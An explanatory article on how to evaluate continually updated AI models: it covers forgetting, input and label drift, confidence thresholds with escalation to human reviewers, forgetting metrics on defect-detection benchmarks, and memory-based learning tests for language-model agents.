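# Evaluating continually updated AI models on forgetting, drift alarms, selective prediction and escalation to human review

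## What has to be measured when a model keeps changing

A continually updated AI model is one that its developers keep changing after release so that it can learn from newer data. An update can be a full retraining, a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) or a new entry in a memory that the model consults later. The data the model receives also change, for reasons outside the developers' control. Accuracy measured at launch therefore soon stops describing how the current model performs on current inputs.

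Suppose a company receives ten thousand customer messages a month. A classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes) sends each message to one of four teams: billing, deliveries, returns or technical faults. At the end of each month, the company retrains it on that month's messages, which staff have labelled with the correct team. When the classifier's confidence is low, an employee chooses the team instead.

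The company is invented, but systems like this exist. *COTA* (Molino, Zheng and Wang, 2018) describes one at Uber that classifies support tickets and picks candidate answers for the staff who reply. *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes an assistant for big-data platforms that labels tickets with a language model and routes them by confidence, which reduces the manual work of assigning them. *Cognitive system to achieve human-level accuracy in automated assignment* (2018) describes an email-ticket router that three customers already had in production, and lists changes in how people phrase their requests under future work.

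### Continual learning and forgetting

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data, meaning one whose distribution changes over time. "Incrementally" means that new learning should add to earlier learning without erasing it.

Neural networks are bad at learning incrementally. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights to reduce its errors on the current examples, which pushes them away from the values that suited earlier examples. If there are few returns in April, retraining on that month's data does little to preserve the weights that made the company's classifier good at returns. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting, a rapid and drastic loss of earlier abilities during new training. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990,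 demonstrated that the many small weight changes do not mostly cancel out, contrary to a 1986 guess by Hinton and colleagues. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn the old and new examples when they are mixed together, so a lack of capacity is not the cause.

An obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep every old example and retrain from scratch. Many companies do this, which takes a lot of computing, but others can't. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studies Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. The machines produce too much sensor data to store. Earlier configurations stay in operation after new ones arrive, so forgetting would mean worse predictions for equipment still in use.

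Large language models mostly avoid the problem because they don't learn in this way once deployed. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026), a leading model's weights stay fixed after deployment, and what looks like memory of a user comes from notes in a separate database. Adding a note doesn't change the weights, but it can change how the system handles requests it used to handle well, so those requests need to be re-tested after this kind of update too.

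Retention alone is a poor goal. Stability is the ability to keep what a model has learned, plasticity is the ability to learn something new, and gaining one often means losing some of the other. This tension is called the stability–plasticity dilemma, which *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) traces to Grossberg's 1980 work. A classifier that is never retrained has perfect stability, but it will keep sending questions about last month's new subscription plan to the wrong team. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that stability is not the same as immutability, and that stability and plasticity need to be judged together over time. Plasticity can also decline on its own, when changes left by earlier training make a network steadily worse at learning. A low forgetting score therefore means little without a measure of how much the model learned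 in the same period.

### Drift in the inputs and drift in the labels

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives. It comes in two forms, and whether forgetting is a fault depends on which one occurs.

Sometimes only the inputs change. The company launches a smart thermostat and messages about it start to arrive, but every earlier message still belongs with the same team. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, call this virtual drift, while noting that other writers have used the term in several senses. Virtual drift can bring inputs of a kind the model has never seen, like the thermostat messages, or many more inputs of a kind that was rare in training. After a product recall, for example, a fault that accounted for a dozen training examples can suddenly account for a large share of new messages, and the classifier's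 rough guess about them is no longer good enough.

In other cases the correct answer changes. In March the company moves refund disputes from billing to returns, so the correct label for the same sentence, "I sent it back and you still charged me", changes from billing to returns. Cossu and colleagues call this real drift. A classifier that perfectly retains its old knowledge about refunds will now misroute every such message. Either form of drift can be abrupt or gradual, and either can recur, as when returns surge every January.

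*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as those that route support tickets. It adds some practical variants in which the frequencies of the correct options change, customers ask for something that no option covers, or somebody reorders, rewords or extends the list itself.

None of this means that accuracy must fall. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) states that a shift in input features is neither necessary nor sufficient as a predictor of accuracy. If customers switch to writing short messages on their phones, the classifier may still be just as accurate. The refund decision, however, breaks part of the routing without changing the text of the messages, so drift detectors that examine only inputs cannot detect it.

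### Changing the model or changing the data

Forgetting and drift both appear as a lower score, so they are easy to confuse. Evaluators can measure forgetting by testing each version of the model on the same data, and drift by testing a single version as the data changes.

The company can do both if it has saved two things: a copy of the model that was in service in January, and a labelled sample of January messages that it never used for training. In June, after five retrainings, it labels a fresh sample and scores both models on both samples. With invented accuracies, the result might be this:

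| | January messages | June messages |
|---|---|---|
| **January model** | 92% | 88% |
| **June model** | 89% | 86% |

Live accuracy is the share of current messages for which the model in service picks the right team. It fell from 92% in January to 86% in June, and an ordinary dashboard would show only those two cells. The other two explain the fall. The top row shows drift, a four-point drop in accuracy when the messages change but the model stays the same. The left column shows forgetting, a three-point drop when the model changes but the messages stay the same. The right column shows the worst result for the company, which is that after five retrainings its model is two points less accurate on June's messages than the January model would have been.

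There is no single correct way to divide the six-point fall between the two causes. Calculating through the top right cell assigns four points to the data and two to the updates, while calculating through the bottom left cell assigns three to each. The effect of the updates depends on which messages are scored, so it's better to report all four cells than one attribution.

The same fall in live accuracy, from 92% in January to 86% in June, can have different causes. If the January model scores 86% on June messages and the June model still scores 92% on January messages, the change in the data explains the whole fall. If those two scores are reversed, the updates explain it. If the January model would score only 80% on June messages, retraining has recovered six of the twelve points lost to drift, and a manager who responds to the fall by restoring the January model will lower accuracy by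 another six points. Forgetting can also happen while live accuracy stays level. If few people return goods in June, the June model may have lost most of its ability to handle returns without anyone noticing until the following January.

The left column measures forgetting only while the January labels remain correct. Once refund disputes have moved to the returns team, a June model that "fails" on old refund messages is giving the right answer, and the company has to relabel those messages or drop them. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, avoided this problem by using only tasks in which the right label does not depend on the date. The top row can mislead because one month's messages may be harder than another's. Agarwal and Nenkova give the example of Twitter, which raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from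 2018 are longer and name more people and places. Because a change like this can distort a comparison based on one test year, they varied both the training period and the test period.

Agarwal and Nenkova also explain why one design cannot replace the other. Much earlier work compared models trained on different years using a single late test period, which is the right column of the table. This can show that retraining helps on recent data, but showing that a model got worse with time requires testing the same model on several periods. Agarwal and Nenkova tested their own models only on later data, as in deployment, so their design did not measure forgetting either. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) built a fuller grid. They updated a language model on new tweets every three months through 2020 and 2021 and scored each version on held-out tweets from all eight quarters,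 past and future. Continual-learning researchers call a similar grid the accuracy matrix, with one row per stage of learning and one column per task.

Checking whether an updated model has kept its old abilities gets more expensive as models grow more general. A router that chooses among four teams can be tested on all four. In *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, Kanan, Mundt and colleagues report that a working group at an October 2025 seminar concluded that re-testing everything a large general-purpose model could do before an update is often infeasible, because broad test suites are expensive to run and still cover its abilities only sparsely.

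### Answering or passing the case on

Accuracy treats every message alike, but the company can hand the doubtful ones to a person. Selective prediction means letting a model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) follows the standard description of a selective classifier as a classifier that proposes an answer and a selector that decides whether to give it. The simplest selector compares the classifier's highest class probability with a fixed number.

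Suppose the company sets that number at 0.9, and 8,000 of the month's 10,000 messages pass. These 8,000 are the accepted cases. Coverage, the share of all cases that the model decides alone, is 80%. If 240 of the accepted messages go to the wrong team, the selective risk, meaning the error rate among accepted cases, is 3%. A higher threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident decisions are more often correct, also lowers the risk. Summary scores such as AURC measure this trade-off across all thresholds.

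Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for a model to withhold a prediction, ambiguity and novelty. A message that complains about a late parcel and a double charge in the same sentence is ambiguous. A question about a new thermostat in the week of its launch is novel. More training data of the usual kind will not resolve the ambiguity, but the model should be able to handle the novel question after an update or two.

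In a laboratory, a case ends when the model abstains, but in the company the 2,000 remaining messages are escalated to human reviewers, who must handle each one. Escalation helps only if the reviewers do better than the classifier would have done on those messages, and only if there are enough reviewers to read them. The size of their queue can also change while the threshold stays the same. A retrained model may assign higher probabilities overall, so that 9,000 messages now pass the 0.9 threshold and the queue halves, whether or not the extra 1,000 are safe to accept.

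Drift can change coverage too, and *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) bases an alarm on this. It computes a bound that coverage should satisfy on familiar data and treats a violation as evidence of a shift. This works for a fixed model, but just after retraining, a jump in coverage could just as well come from the new weights.

### Why the measures grew up apart

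Continual-learning research began with catastrophic forgetting in neural networks, and its tests still reflect that. Researchers typically split an existing dataset into a sequence of tasks, train the network on each for as long as necessary, and then re-test it on all the earlier ones. Cossu and colleagues observe that these sequences contain almost exclusively virtual drift, in which the inputs change but the old answers stay correct. Any drop in performance on an old task therefore counts against the model.

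Data-stream research started with sources that produce data continuously, such as sensors. The learner sees each item once, under tight limits on time and memory. It predicts a label, receives the correct one and learns from it. Its score is the running record of those predictions, and the learner is never retested on old material. If an old situation returns, the learner learns it again. A system can therefore forget everything it knew last year and still get the best score, which is quite unreasonable for Bosch, though reasonable for a stream in which last year's answers are now wrong.

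Hendrickx and colleagues date the study of selective prediction, or the reject option, to 1970 at the latest. This research mostly assumed a fixed model. Liang (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, notes that most earlier methods also assumed that deployment data follow the same distribution as the training data. Under these assumptions, researchers had little reason to ask whether a threshold still works after an update.

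Since then, some researchers have tried to join the first two fields under the name streaming continual learning. *Preface to the Proceedings of the 1st Streaming Continual Learning Bridge*, by Gomes, Cossu and colleagues, reports on a meeting held for that purpose in Singapore in January 2026 and attributes the fields' earlier lack of contact to differences in approach, assumptions and metrics. Cossu and colleagues suggest running both kinds of test on the same stream, using the running record to measure adaptation and the re-test to measure retention.

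Some methods combine the two traditions. Many continual learners keep a small store of old examples and replay them during training. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, add a drift detector to that store. When a known class reappears looking different, they replace its old examples with current ones. *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026) proposes removing the influence of outdated data from the model, using techniques that other researchers developed for privacy requests. Gomes and colleagues list what "avoiding forgetting" should mean under real drift as an open question. The answer is fairly clear for the company's refund messages, but only because somebody recorded the date the rule changed.

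### Four questions, in the order they arise

When a monitor signals that June's messages no longer resemble the reference data, whoever runs the router has to decide whether to believe it. A false alarm wastes staff time on labelling and perhaps leads to an unnecessary retraining, while a missed change means that customers are misrouted. Waiting for certainty is also risky, so the SHIFT-JEV procedure of Saeed and colleagues switches to a stricter threshold as soon as an alarm sounds. The model then decides fewer cases alone, which gives reviewers more work before anyone has fixed the problem.

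Once labelled examples of the new messages arrive, the company can update the model. It then has to check whether the classifier learned the new material without getting worse on the old, so both the left and right columns of the table matter. SHIFT-JEV accepts an update only if accuracy on held-out new examples shows a statistically significant improvement and accuracy on stored older examples drops by no more than five points. Otherwise it restores the previous model. The five-point limit is a choice, and a company that still sells its old products might choose a smaller one.

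The next thing to check is the threshold, because a confidence of 0.9 may no longer mean what it did before. The new model computes its probabilities with different weights, and even after a rollback the old model faces different messages, so Saeed and colleagues set a new threshold in both cases. They use labelled data reserved for this purpose, and their guarantee covers only data that resemble that sample, not shifts that nobody has yet seen.

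The last question is whether the right messages reach the reviewers. A queue of the correct length can still hold the wrong cases if the classifier misroutes refund messages with high confidence and has low confidence on delivery messages it would have routed correctly. The reviewers' decisions also become labels for the next retraining. Reviewers never see the messages that the classifier misrouted with high confidence, so unless someone audits a sample of the accepted cases, the next model may learn the same mistakes.

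## Measuring forgetting: benchmarks for industrial inspection

The accuracy matrix extends the ticket router's two-by-two grid to one row per update and one column per task. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defined the matrix and three summary scores that later papers still use. The system learns T tasks one after another, and after each one the evaluators test the system on held-out data from all T tasks. R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after the system has learned task i.

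Suppose a factory camera has to spot defective products. It learns bottles first, then cables, then capsules, with these invented accuracies:

| | Bottles | Cables | Capsules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After learning bottles** | 0.90 | | |
| **After learning cables** | 0.94 | 0.88 | |
| **After learning capsules** | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The diagonal (0.90, 0.88, 0.86) shows each product's score right after the camera learned it. The bottom row shows the current camera's score on each product. The empty cells would hold scores on products the camera had not yet learned.

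Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row: (0.80 + 0.82 + 0.86) / 3 = 0.827.

Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in score on earlier tasks, measured from right after each task was learned to the end of training. The score fell from 0.90 to 0.80 on bottles and from 0.88 to 0.82 on cables, so BWT is (−0.10 − 0.06) / 2 = −0.08. The average excludes capsules because no training followed that task.

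In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry and colleagues (2018) proposed the forgetting measure, which subtracts the current score on each task from the best past score and averages the differences. The bottles score peaked at 0.94 and is now 0.80, a drop of 0.14. The cables score dropped by 0.06, as before, so the average is 0.10.

The gap between 0.08 and 0.10 comes entirely from the bottles. Learning cables raised the camera's accuracy on bottles by four points, and learning capsules then lowered it by fourteen. BWT compares only the first and last scores, so the gain cancels part of the loss. Chaudhry and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted a measure that also reflects changes between those two scores. Forgetting can be negative, when the final score on a task is better than any earlier one. However, successive versions of a model differ a little by chance,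 and the best of ten past scores will usually be a lucky one, so the measure tends to be above zero even if the model has lost nothing of substance.

Forward transfer is calculated from the cells above the diagonal. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the score on each task just before the system trains on it, subtract the score of an untrained network, and average the differences. A positive value means that training on earlier tasks raised the system's average score on tasks it had not yet trained on.

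All of these are averages over tasks, and each task's score is an average over classes. *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) measured forgetting in individual classes, using image classifiers that replay old examples. The difference in forgetting between the most and least forgotten class averaged more than 0.55, and reached 0.71 in the harder of its two benchmarks. Factory staff who check only the average could miss that an inspection model has stopped recognising one kind of crack.

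### Forgetting nothing is easy

A second camera that scores 0.70 in every cell of the matrix would have a BWT and forgetting of 0, while the first camera has lost ten points from its peaks. The first camera is still better on every product by at least ten points, so low forgetting can simply mean that a model learned little to begin with.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommended BWT and forward transfer for choosing between models with similar final average accuracy. When accuracy differs, ranking by BWT can put the less accurate system first, as it would in one of their own tests. The test has 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. They compared their method, GEM, with 20 small separate networks, one per task. GEM stores some old examples and alters any weight change that would increase the errors on them. The separate networks cannot interfere with each other,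 so their BWT is 0 whatever they learn. After five passes over each task's data, GEM reached a final average accuracy of 0.89 with a BWT of −0.02, and the separate networks reached 0.67 with a BWT of 0.

The same experiment shows that a network can score worse on forgetting because it learned each task better. A single network with no protection against forgetting had a BWT of −0.08 after one training pass per task and −0.40 after five. Its final average accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.43, which accounts for only about a third of the change in BWT. The rest comes from higher accuracy right after learning each task, which the two published scores imply rose from about 0.61 to 0.81 on average. Most of the extra forgetting was therefore a loss of accuracy that the one-pass network never had.

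*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) raises two further objections to the measure of Chaudhry and colleagues. The measure is a plain difference, so it gives the same value to ten-point losses that mean quite different things. It also counts confusion between similar classes as forgetting. If a classifier trained only on cats then learns lynxes, it will mislabel some cats because the task has become harder, even if it has lost nothing it learned about cats.

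### Defect detectors that remember how to guess

Industrial inspection is a good place to study these scores because factories add products over time and keep making the old ones. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (Weatherly and Lin, 2026) compares six defect detectors on several sequences of tasks. The main sequence uses MVTec-AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 kinds of object and material. The detectors learn these categories in alphabetical order, from bottles to zippers, and train only on images without defects, since factories have few examples of defects. At test time, a detector gives each image an anomaly score.

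The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Recall is the share of defective images that the detector flags, which it does when an image scores above the 97.5th percentile of its scores on training images. Weatherly and Lin calculate forgetting from AUROC with the final-row formula above.

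Another test is meant to be closer to what happens on a production line, where a single product gradually changes in appearance as lamps age or a camera slips out of position. It uses photographs of magnetic tiles, distorted a little more in each of ten successive tasks, with separate runs for colour, blur and geometry (rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing).

Three of the six methods, DNE, IUF and UCAD, were designed for continual defect detection. PatchCore and EfficientAD are ordinary detectors. Weatherly and Lin added replay of 100 defect-free images from earlier tasks to both, and they developed the sixth method, DINOSaur, themselves.

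| Method | AUROC, 15 products | Recall, 15 products | Forgetting, 15 products | AUROC, geometric drift | Forgetting, geometric drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNE | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.012 | 0.480 | 0.032 |
| IUF | 0.508 | 0.074 | −0.066 | 0.525 | 0.002 |
| UCAD | 0.798 | 0.552 | 0.000 | 0.480 | 0.007 |
| PatchCore with replay | 0.925 | 0.804 | 0.023 | 0.509 | −0.008 |
| EfficientAD with replay | 0.529 | 0.071 | 0.051 | 0.510 | −0.004 |
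| DINOSaur | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.519 | 0.013 |

On the 15 products, IUF has the best forgetting score of the six methods but flags only 7% of the defects. PatchCore flags 80% but ranks fifth on forgetting. DNE forgets very little but flags no defects.

IUF's negative forgetting score means that it got better at earlier products as it trained on later ones, but only from worse than chance to roughly chance. Forgetting is the best earlier score minus the final score, so an average of −0.066 with a final AUROC of about 0.51 implies that IUF's best earlier scores averaged less than 0.5. PatchCore's negative forgetting under colour drift was a more meaningful improvement. It had a forgetting score of −0.043 with an AUROC of 0.836, so further training on distorted tiles helped it with the earlier ones.

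These results don't prove that DNE and IUF are useless. Weatherly and Lin point out that some earlier evaluations of both methods used artificial defects during training, which makes the problem much easier. Weatherly and Lin used one learning rate for every method they trained, and chose DINOSaur's two main settings by its average AUROC on the same five test sequences, so the comparison probably favours their own method somewhat. But even if DNE were better tuned, a detector that detects nothing could still have a forgetting score near zero.

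DINOSaur is the opposite case, a good detector whose design prevents forgetting. It passes each image through a pretrained vision network whose weights never change (a frozen backbone). The network divides the image into 196 patches and describes each one with a list of numbers. For each new product, DINOSaur stores a sample of the descriptions found at each position in images of defect-free items, leaving the stores for earlier products unchanged. To inspect an image, it first picks the stored product whose average image description is closest to that of the new image. It then measures the distance between each patch's description and the nearest stored description from the same part of the image. The largest distance is the anomaly score.

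Weatherly and Lin call this "zero forgetting by construction", yet the table shows forgetting of 0.013 under geometric drift. The weights and the old stores are fixed, so the forgetting most likely comes from the step that picks a store. Bottles and zippers look so different that adding zippers hardly affects which store a bottle gets. But successive tasks in the tile sequence show the same tile at slightly different angles, so each new store adds another chance of picking the wrong one.

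Freezing the backbone has other drawbacks. Storage grows with every product, to about 107 megabytes for the 15 in MVTec-AD. The backbone also can't learn new ways to describe images, so DINOSaur depends on the original descriptions being good enough. They were good enough for colour and blur, with AUROCs of 0.928 and 0.891. Under geometric drift, all six methods were close to guessing, which their forgetting scores, between −0.008 and 0.032, don't show.

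Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo (2026), in *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection*, propose a check that would catch such cases. They work with records of network traffic, where the anomalies are attacks, and run every task sequence with several reference strategies. Training a separate expert for each task shows whether the detector can learn the tasks at all, while plain sequential training shows whether the sequence causes forgetting. The experts have zero forgetting by definition, but in one sequence the expert version of the DAGMM detector reached an AUROC of only 0.591, compared with 0.620 under plain sequential training. Here the detector can't do the task, so protecting it against forgetting won't help.

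Measured forgetting can be above zero even when a system keeps all its old training data. In Faber and colleagues' results, a strategy that trains on all the data so far still had average forgetting of 6.4 points with one detector, in a sequence where plain sequential training had 31.0. They trace this strategy's weak detection to tasks of very unequal size. Performance on an old task can therefore drop because a large new task outweighs it in the training data.

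### One name, several formulas

Papers calculate forgetting with different formulas, so readers have to check the formulas before comparing results. *Exploring Multimodal Prompts For Unsupervised Continuous Anomaly Detection* (2026), which also studies defect detection, uses the bottom row of the matrix, as Weatherly and Lin do. In *InCLAD*, Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo (2026) test nine defect detectors on 17 task sequences that they built from five public datasets. Their average accuracy is the mean of every cell on and below the diagonal, and their BWT compares each score below the diagonal with the score for the same task right after learning it. Faber and colleagues calculate forgetting after every update, add up the results and divide by the number of tasks.

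Applied to the invented camera, the formulas give:

| Name | Formula from | What it averages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | Bottom row | 0.827 |
| Average accuracy | Marcjan and colleagues | Diagonal and everything below it | 0.867 |
| BWT | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | Bottom row against diagonal | −0.08 |
| BWT | Marcjan and colleagues | Everything below the diagonal against diagonal | −0.04 |
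| Forgetting | Chaudhry and colleagues | Best past score against bottom row | 0.10 |
| Forgetting | Faber and colleagues | Best score so far against current score, over all updates | 0.033 |

These values are all for the same camera. The last is so low because forgetting was zero after the camera's second task, and because the formula divides by three tasks although only two updates could have caused forgetting. Faber and colleagues also include the current score when they look for the best one, so their measure can never be negative and would not show PatchCore's improvement under colour drift.

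Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, give another version, which averages the loss on a task over all later updates. For the bottles this average is 0.03, although the camera ended ten points below where it started.

Either choice is reasonable. The bottom row describes the system that a factory would use from now on, and the whole triangle describes its service over the entire period. But averaging over the triangle gives earlier tasks more weight, because it counts the first task after every update and the last task only once. For example, if three products have constant scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and there is no forgetting, the triangle average is 0.833 when they are learned from easiest to hardest and 0.767 when the order is reversed. The bottom row averages 0.8 in both cases. Marcjan and colleagues report an average AUROC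 of 0.764 for sequences that begin with easy products and 0.708 for those that begin with hard ones. They suggest that an easy start stabilises learning, but some of the difference may come from the weighting.

Marcjan and colleagues' longest sequence has 27 products. With the easiest products first, detectors without protection against forgetting had an average AUROC of 0.526 and a BWT of −0.026. This looks like another case of detectors that learned nothing and so had nothing to forget. By the printed formulas, they would have scored only about 0.55 immediately after training on a product, while the protected versions would have scored about 0.80. That gap seems to conflict with the paper's statement that protection mainly improves performance on earlier tasks.

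The numbers better fit the opposite diagnosis, that these detectors learned every product and then lost nearly all of what they had learned. Suppose each product scores 0.85 when new, drops to 0.50 at the next update and stays there. The average AUROC would be 0.525, almost exactly the published value. The printed BWT formula would give −0.35, but the average change per update would be only −0.026, because most updates come after the drop. This diagnosis holds if the published column contains changes per update, which can be checked with the full matrix but not with rounded averages.

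Definitions of forward transfer vary even more. *Gradient Episodic Memory* subtracts an untrained network's score on a task from the model's score just before training on that task. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead uses the score after training and subtracts the score of a separate model trained only on that task, much as tests of language-model agents measure the gain over a stateless baseline. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) averages all the cells above the diagonal without subtracting a baseline, following a 2018 proposal by Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues that also combined several such metrics into a composite score.

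Papers calculate forward transfer in different ways, so the same results can give different values. Suppose a system has to tell ten digits apart. On the second task, an untrained network scores 0.10, and the system scores 0.12 before training on it and 0.88 afterwards. A separate model reaches 0.85. Forward transfer is 0.02 if the untrained network's score is subtracted from the system's score before training, 0.03 if the separate model's score is subtracted from the system's score after training, and 0.12 if the score before training is used alone. Most of that 0.12 is what guessing would achieve. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* reports values near 0.1 in a ten-digit test and explains that they are close to random accuracy. Under the 2017 formula, which subtracts the untrained network's score, they would be close to zero.

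### What happens between two tests

The matrix has one row per finished update, so it does not show what happens during an update. The camera's accuracy on bottles was 0.94 before it learned capsules and 0.80 afterwards. The matrix would be the same whether accuracy declined smoothly or fell to 0.50 within the first few training steps and then mostly recovered.

In 2022, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars tested networks after every training step and showed that such collapses happen even with methods meant to prevent forgetting. They called this the stability gap. With replay, a network starting a new task makes many errors on the new examples and few on the replayed old ones, so nearly all the changes to its weights come from the new task. Only after performance on the old examples has deteriorated do their errors become large enough to change the weights substantially, which lets performance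 recover.

Whether this matters depends on how the factory updates the model in its camera. If it trains a copy overnight and swaps it in when training finishes, the collapsed version never inspects any bottles. If the model trains while it inspects, defective bottles get through during the collapse, even if the model scores well at the end of the update.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato already allowed for a matrix with more rows than tasks, up to one row per training example, so that each column becomes a learning curve. The obstacle is the amount of testing, because each extra row requires another test on every task.

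Data-stream researchers avoid that burden by using their running record of predictions. Online accuracy is the share of these predictions that are right. It measures performance at every moment, including during the collapses, but only on the data arriving then.

A system that has learned nothing about images can also have high online accuracy. Suppose a worn tool produces defects until someone replaces it, so that runs of 20 defective items alternate with runs of 20 sound ones. A rule that always predicts the previous item's correct label is wrong once per run, so its online accuracy is 95%. If the same items arrive in random order, its accuracy falls to about 50%.

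In 2023, Hammoud and colleagues showed that blind classifiers, which predict from recent labels without looking at the image, can reach high online accuracy on image streams, where neighbouring examples often share a label. Existing continual learners also scored well on this measure while retaining little, which suggests that they too had partly learned to follow the order of the labels. Hammoud and colleagues propose testing the model on examples slightly further ahead in the stream, where the latest label no longer reveals the answer. A simpler precaution is to run a blind classifier on the same stream and report its score next to the model's.

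### Knowledge that a few examples restore

A low score on an old task can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it can't currently use it. Inamdar and colleagues distinguished between the two by giving the model a few examples from the task before testing it. They trained image classifiers on sequences of 5 to 20 tasks, using handwritten digits and small photographs. After each task, they saved the model, adapted copies of it to every task in the sequence with 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples, and tested each copy. A sequence of 20 tasks required 2,000 tests per method.

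Without reminders, methods that replay old examples did well on earlier tasks, as usual, and plain sequential training was often close to random. With five examples as reminders, plain sequential training recovered most of what it had lost and came close to the replay methods. The same number of examples helped much less on tasks the model had never seen, so something from the earlier training must have survived, and the model was not simply learning the old tasks from scratch.

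The reminders also revealed differences in plasticity. Researchers usually measure plasticity by the score right after full training on a task, and the methods scored nearly the same on that measure. But their scores differed widely after they adapted to future tasks with ten examples. EWC, which protects old knowledge by penalising changes to the weights that matter most for it, became steadily worse at learning new tasks in the longer sequences.

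Inamdar and colleagues add a score for adaptation speed, the area under the curve of error against the number of examples. They rescale the error so that each model's worst counts as 1 and its best as 0, and a lower area means faster adaptation. By this score, replay methods adapted more slowly than plain sequential training, although they reached high accuracy in the end. But the rescaling hides how accurate each model is, so a model that quickly goes from terrible to bad can score better than one that slowly goes from good to excellent. The score should therefore be reported alongside accuracy, as a forgetting score should.

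Inamdar and colleagues conclude that a practitioner may be able to skip replay during training and adapt the model when an old task returns. They tested only image classification, and their procedure assumes that someone knows which task has returned and has labelled examples of it. A factory that plans to make bottles again on Tuesday can photograph a few defect-free bottles on Monday, label them as such and adapt the model overnight. If bottles, cables and capsules arrive in random order on one conveyor belt, there is no time to adapt the model before each change of product, so the relevant measure is the drop in performance without this adaptation.

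## Measuring learning in language-model agents: Continual Learning Bench and similar tests

A language-model agent is a language model that does a job in steps, for instance by running database queries and reading the results. The model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so most agents learn through software that saves notes, searches stored memories, or keeps earlier work in the context, the text the model reads before each response.

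The accuracy matrix is poorly suited to measuring learning in such agents, because they can often perform well on a task before they have any experience of it. High accuracy right after a task is therefore not evidence of learning. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), which arranges software bugs into sequences, defines plasticity as the average success rate on each task immediately after the agent processes it. An agent that solves 70% of the bugs with its memory switched off would still have a plasticity of 0.7.

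Re-testing is also difficult. An agent that keeps its earlier work can look up its answer to an old question instead of working it out again. Each test can also add to the agent's memory, so evaluators would have to test a copy and then discard it. A full matrix for a sequence of 40 questions requires 1,600 answers, compared with 80 for asking every question once with memory and once without.

### The same agent with and without its memory

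Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compare each agent with itself. Their benchmark has six sequences of related problems, 301 problems in all. (They call a whole sequence a task and each problem an instance.)

| Sequence | Problems | What the agent can learn | Reward for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Overlap between reported and true occupied frequencies |
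| Codebase | 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the relevant code and tests are | Share of a 40-step budget left after a successful fix |
| Cohort studies | 20 studies of a fictional disease | How patients' traits affect survival | Improvement over a simple estimate, in bits |
| Database | 40 questions | How the tables store their data | Share of a 15-query budget left after a correct answer |
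| Poker | 120 hands | The habits of three computer opponents | Profit, in big blinds |
| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts | Growth rates by product and city | 1 minus the total error as a share of total sales |

Asawa and colleagues require each sequence of problems to leave room for improvement, share a hidden structure that general training does not reveal, and give the agent enough information to work out that structure. Problems from ordinary benchmarks are unsuitable because they are deliberately unrelated. Two or three domain experts reviewed each sequence.

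Every system attempts each sequence of problems in a stateful run, where it keeps its memory throughout, and in a stateless run, where its memory is wiped before each problem. The gain on a problem is the stateful reward minus the stateless reward, and the gain for the sequence is the sum of these differences. A problem that is hard for the model is hard in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

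The simplest systems keep the full history in the model's context. Others let the model edit a notepad, use a tool called Mem0 to retrieve the ten most relevant memories, or use a method called ACE to maintain a playbook of lessons. Asawa and colleagues also tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which summarise a conversation when it gets too long.

### Three measures, three winners

Three of the systems had these results in the sales sequence, where the highest possible total is 12. The stateless totals and the percentages are calculated from the published rewards and gains.

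| System | Reward with memory | Reward without | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full history | 9.23 | 5.60 | 3.63 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full history | 9.04 | 4.39 | 4.65 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, notepad | 8.11 | 3.16 | 4.95 | 56% |

GPT-5.4 made the best forecasts of the three but gained the least from experience, while Gemini made the worst forecasts and gained the most. The first column matters more to a company that needs forecasts next month, and the gain matters more to a researcher comparing learning methods.

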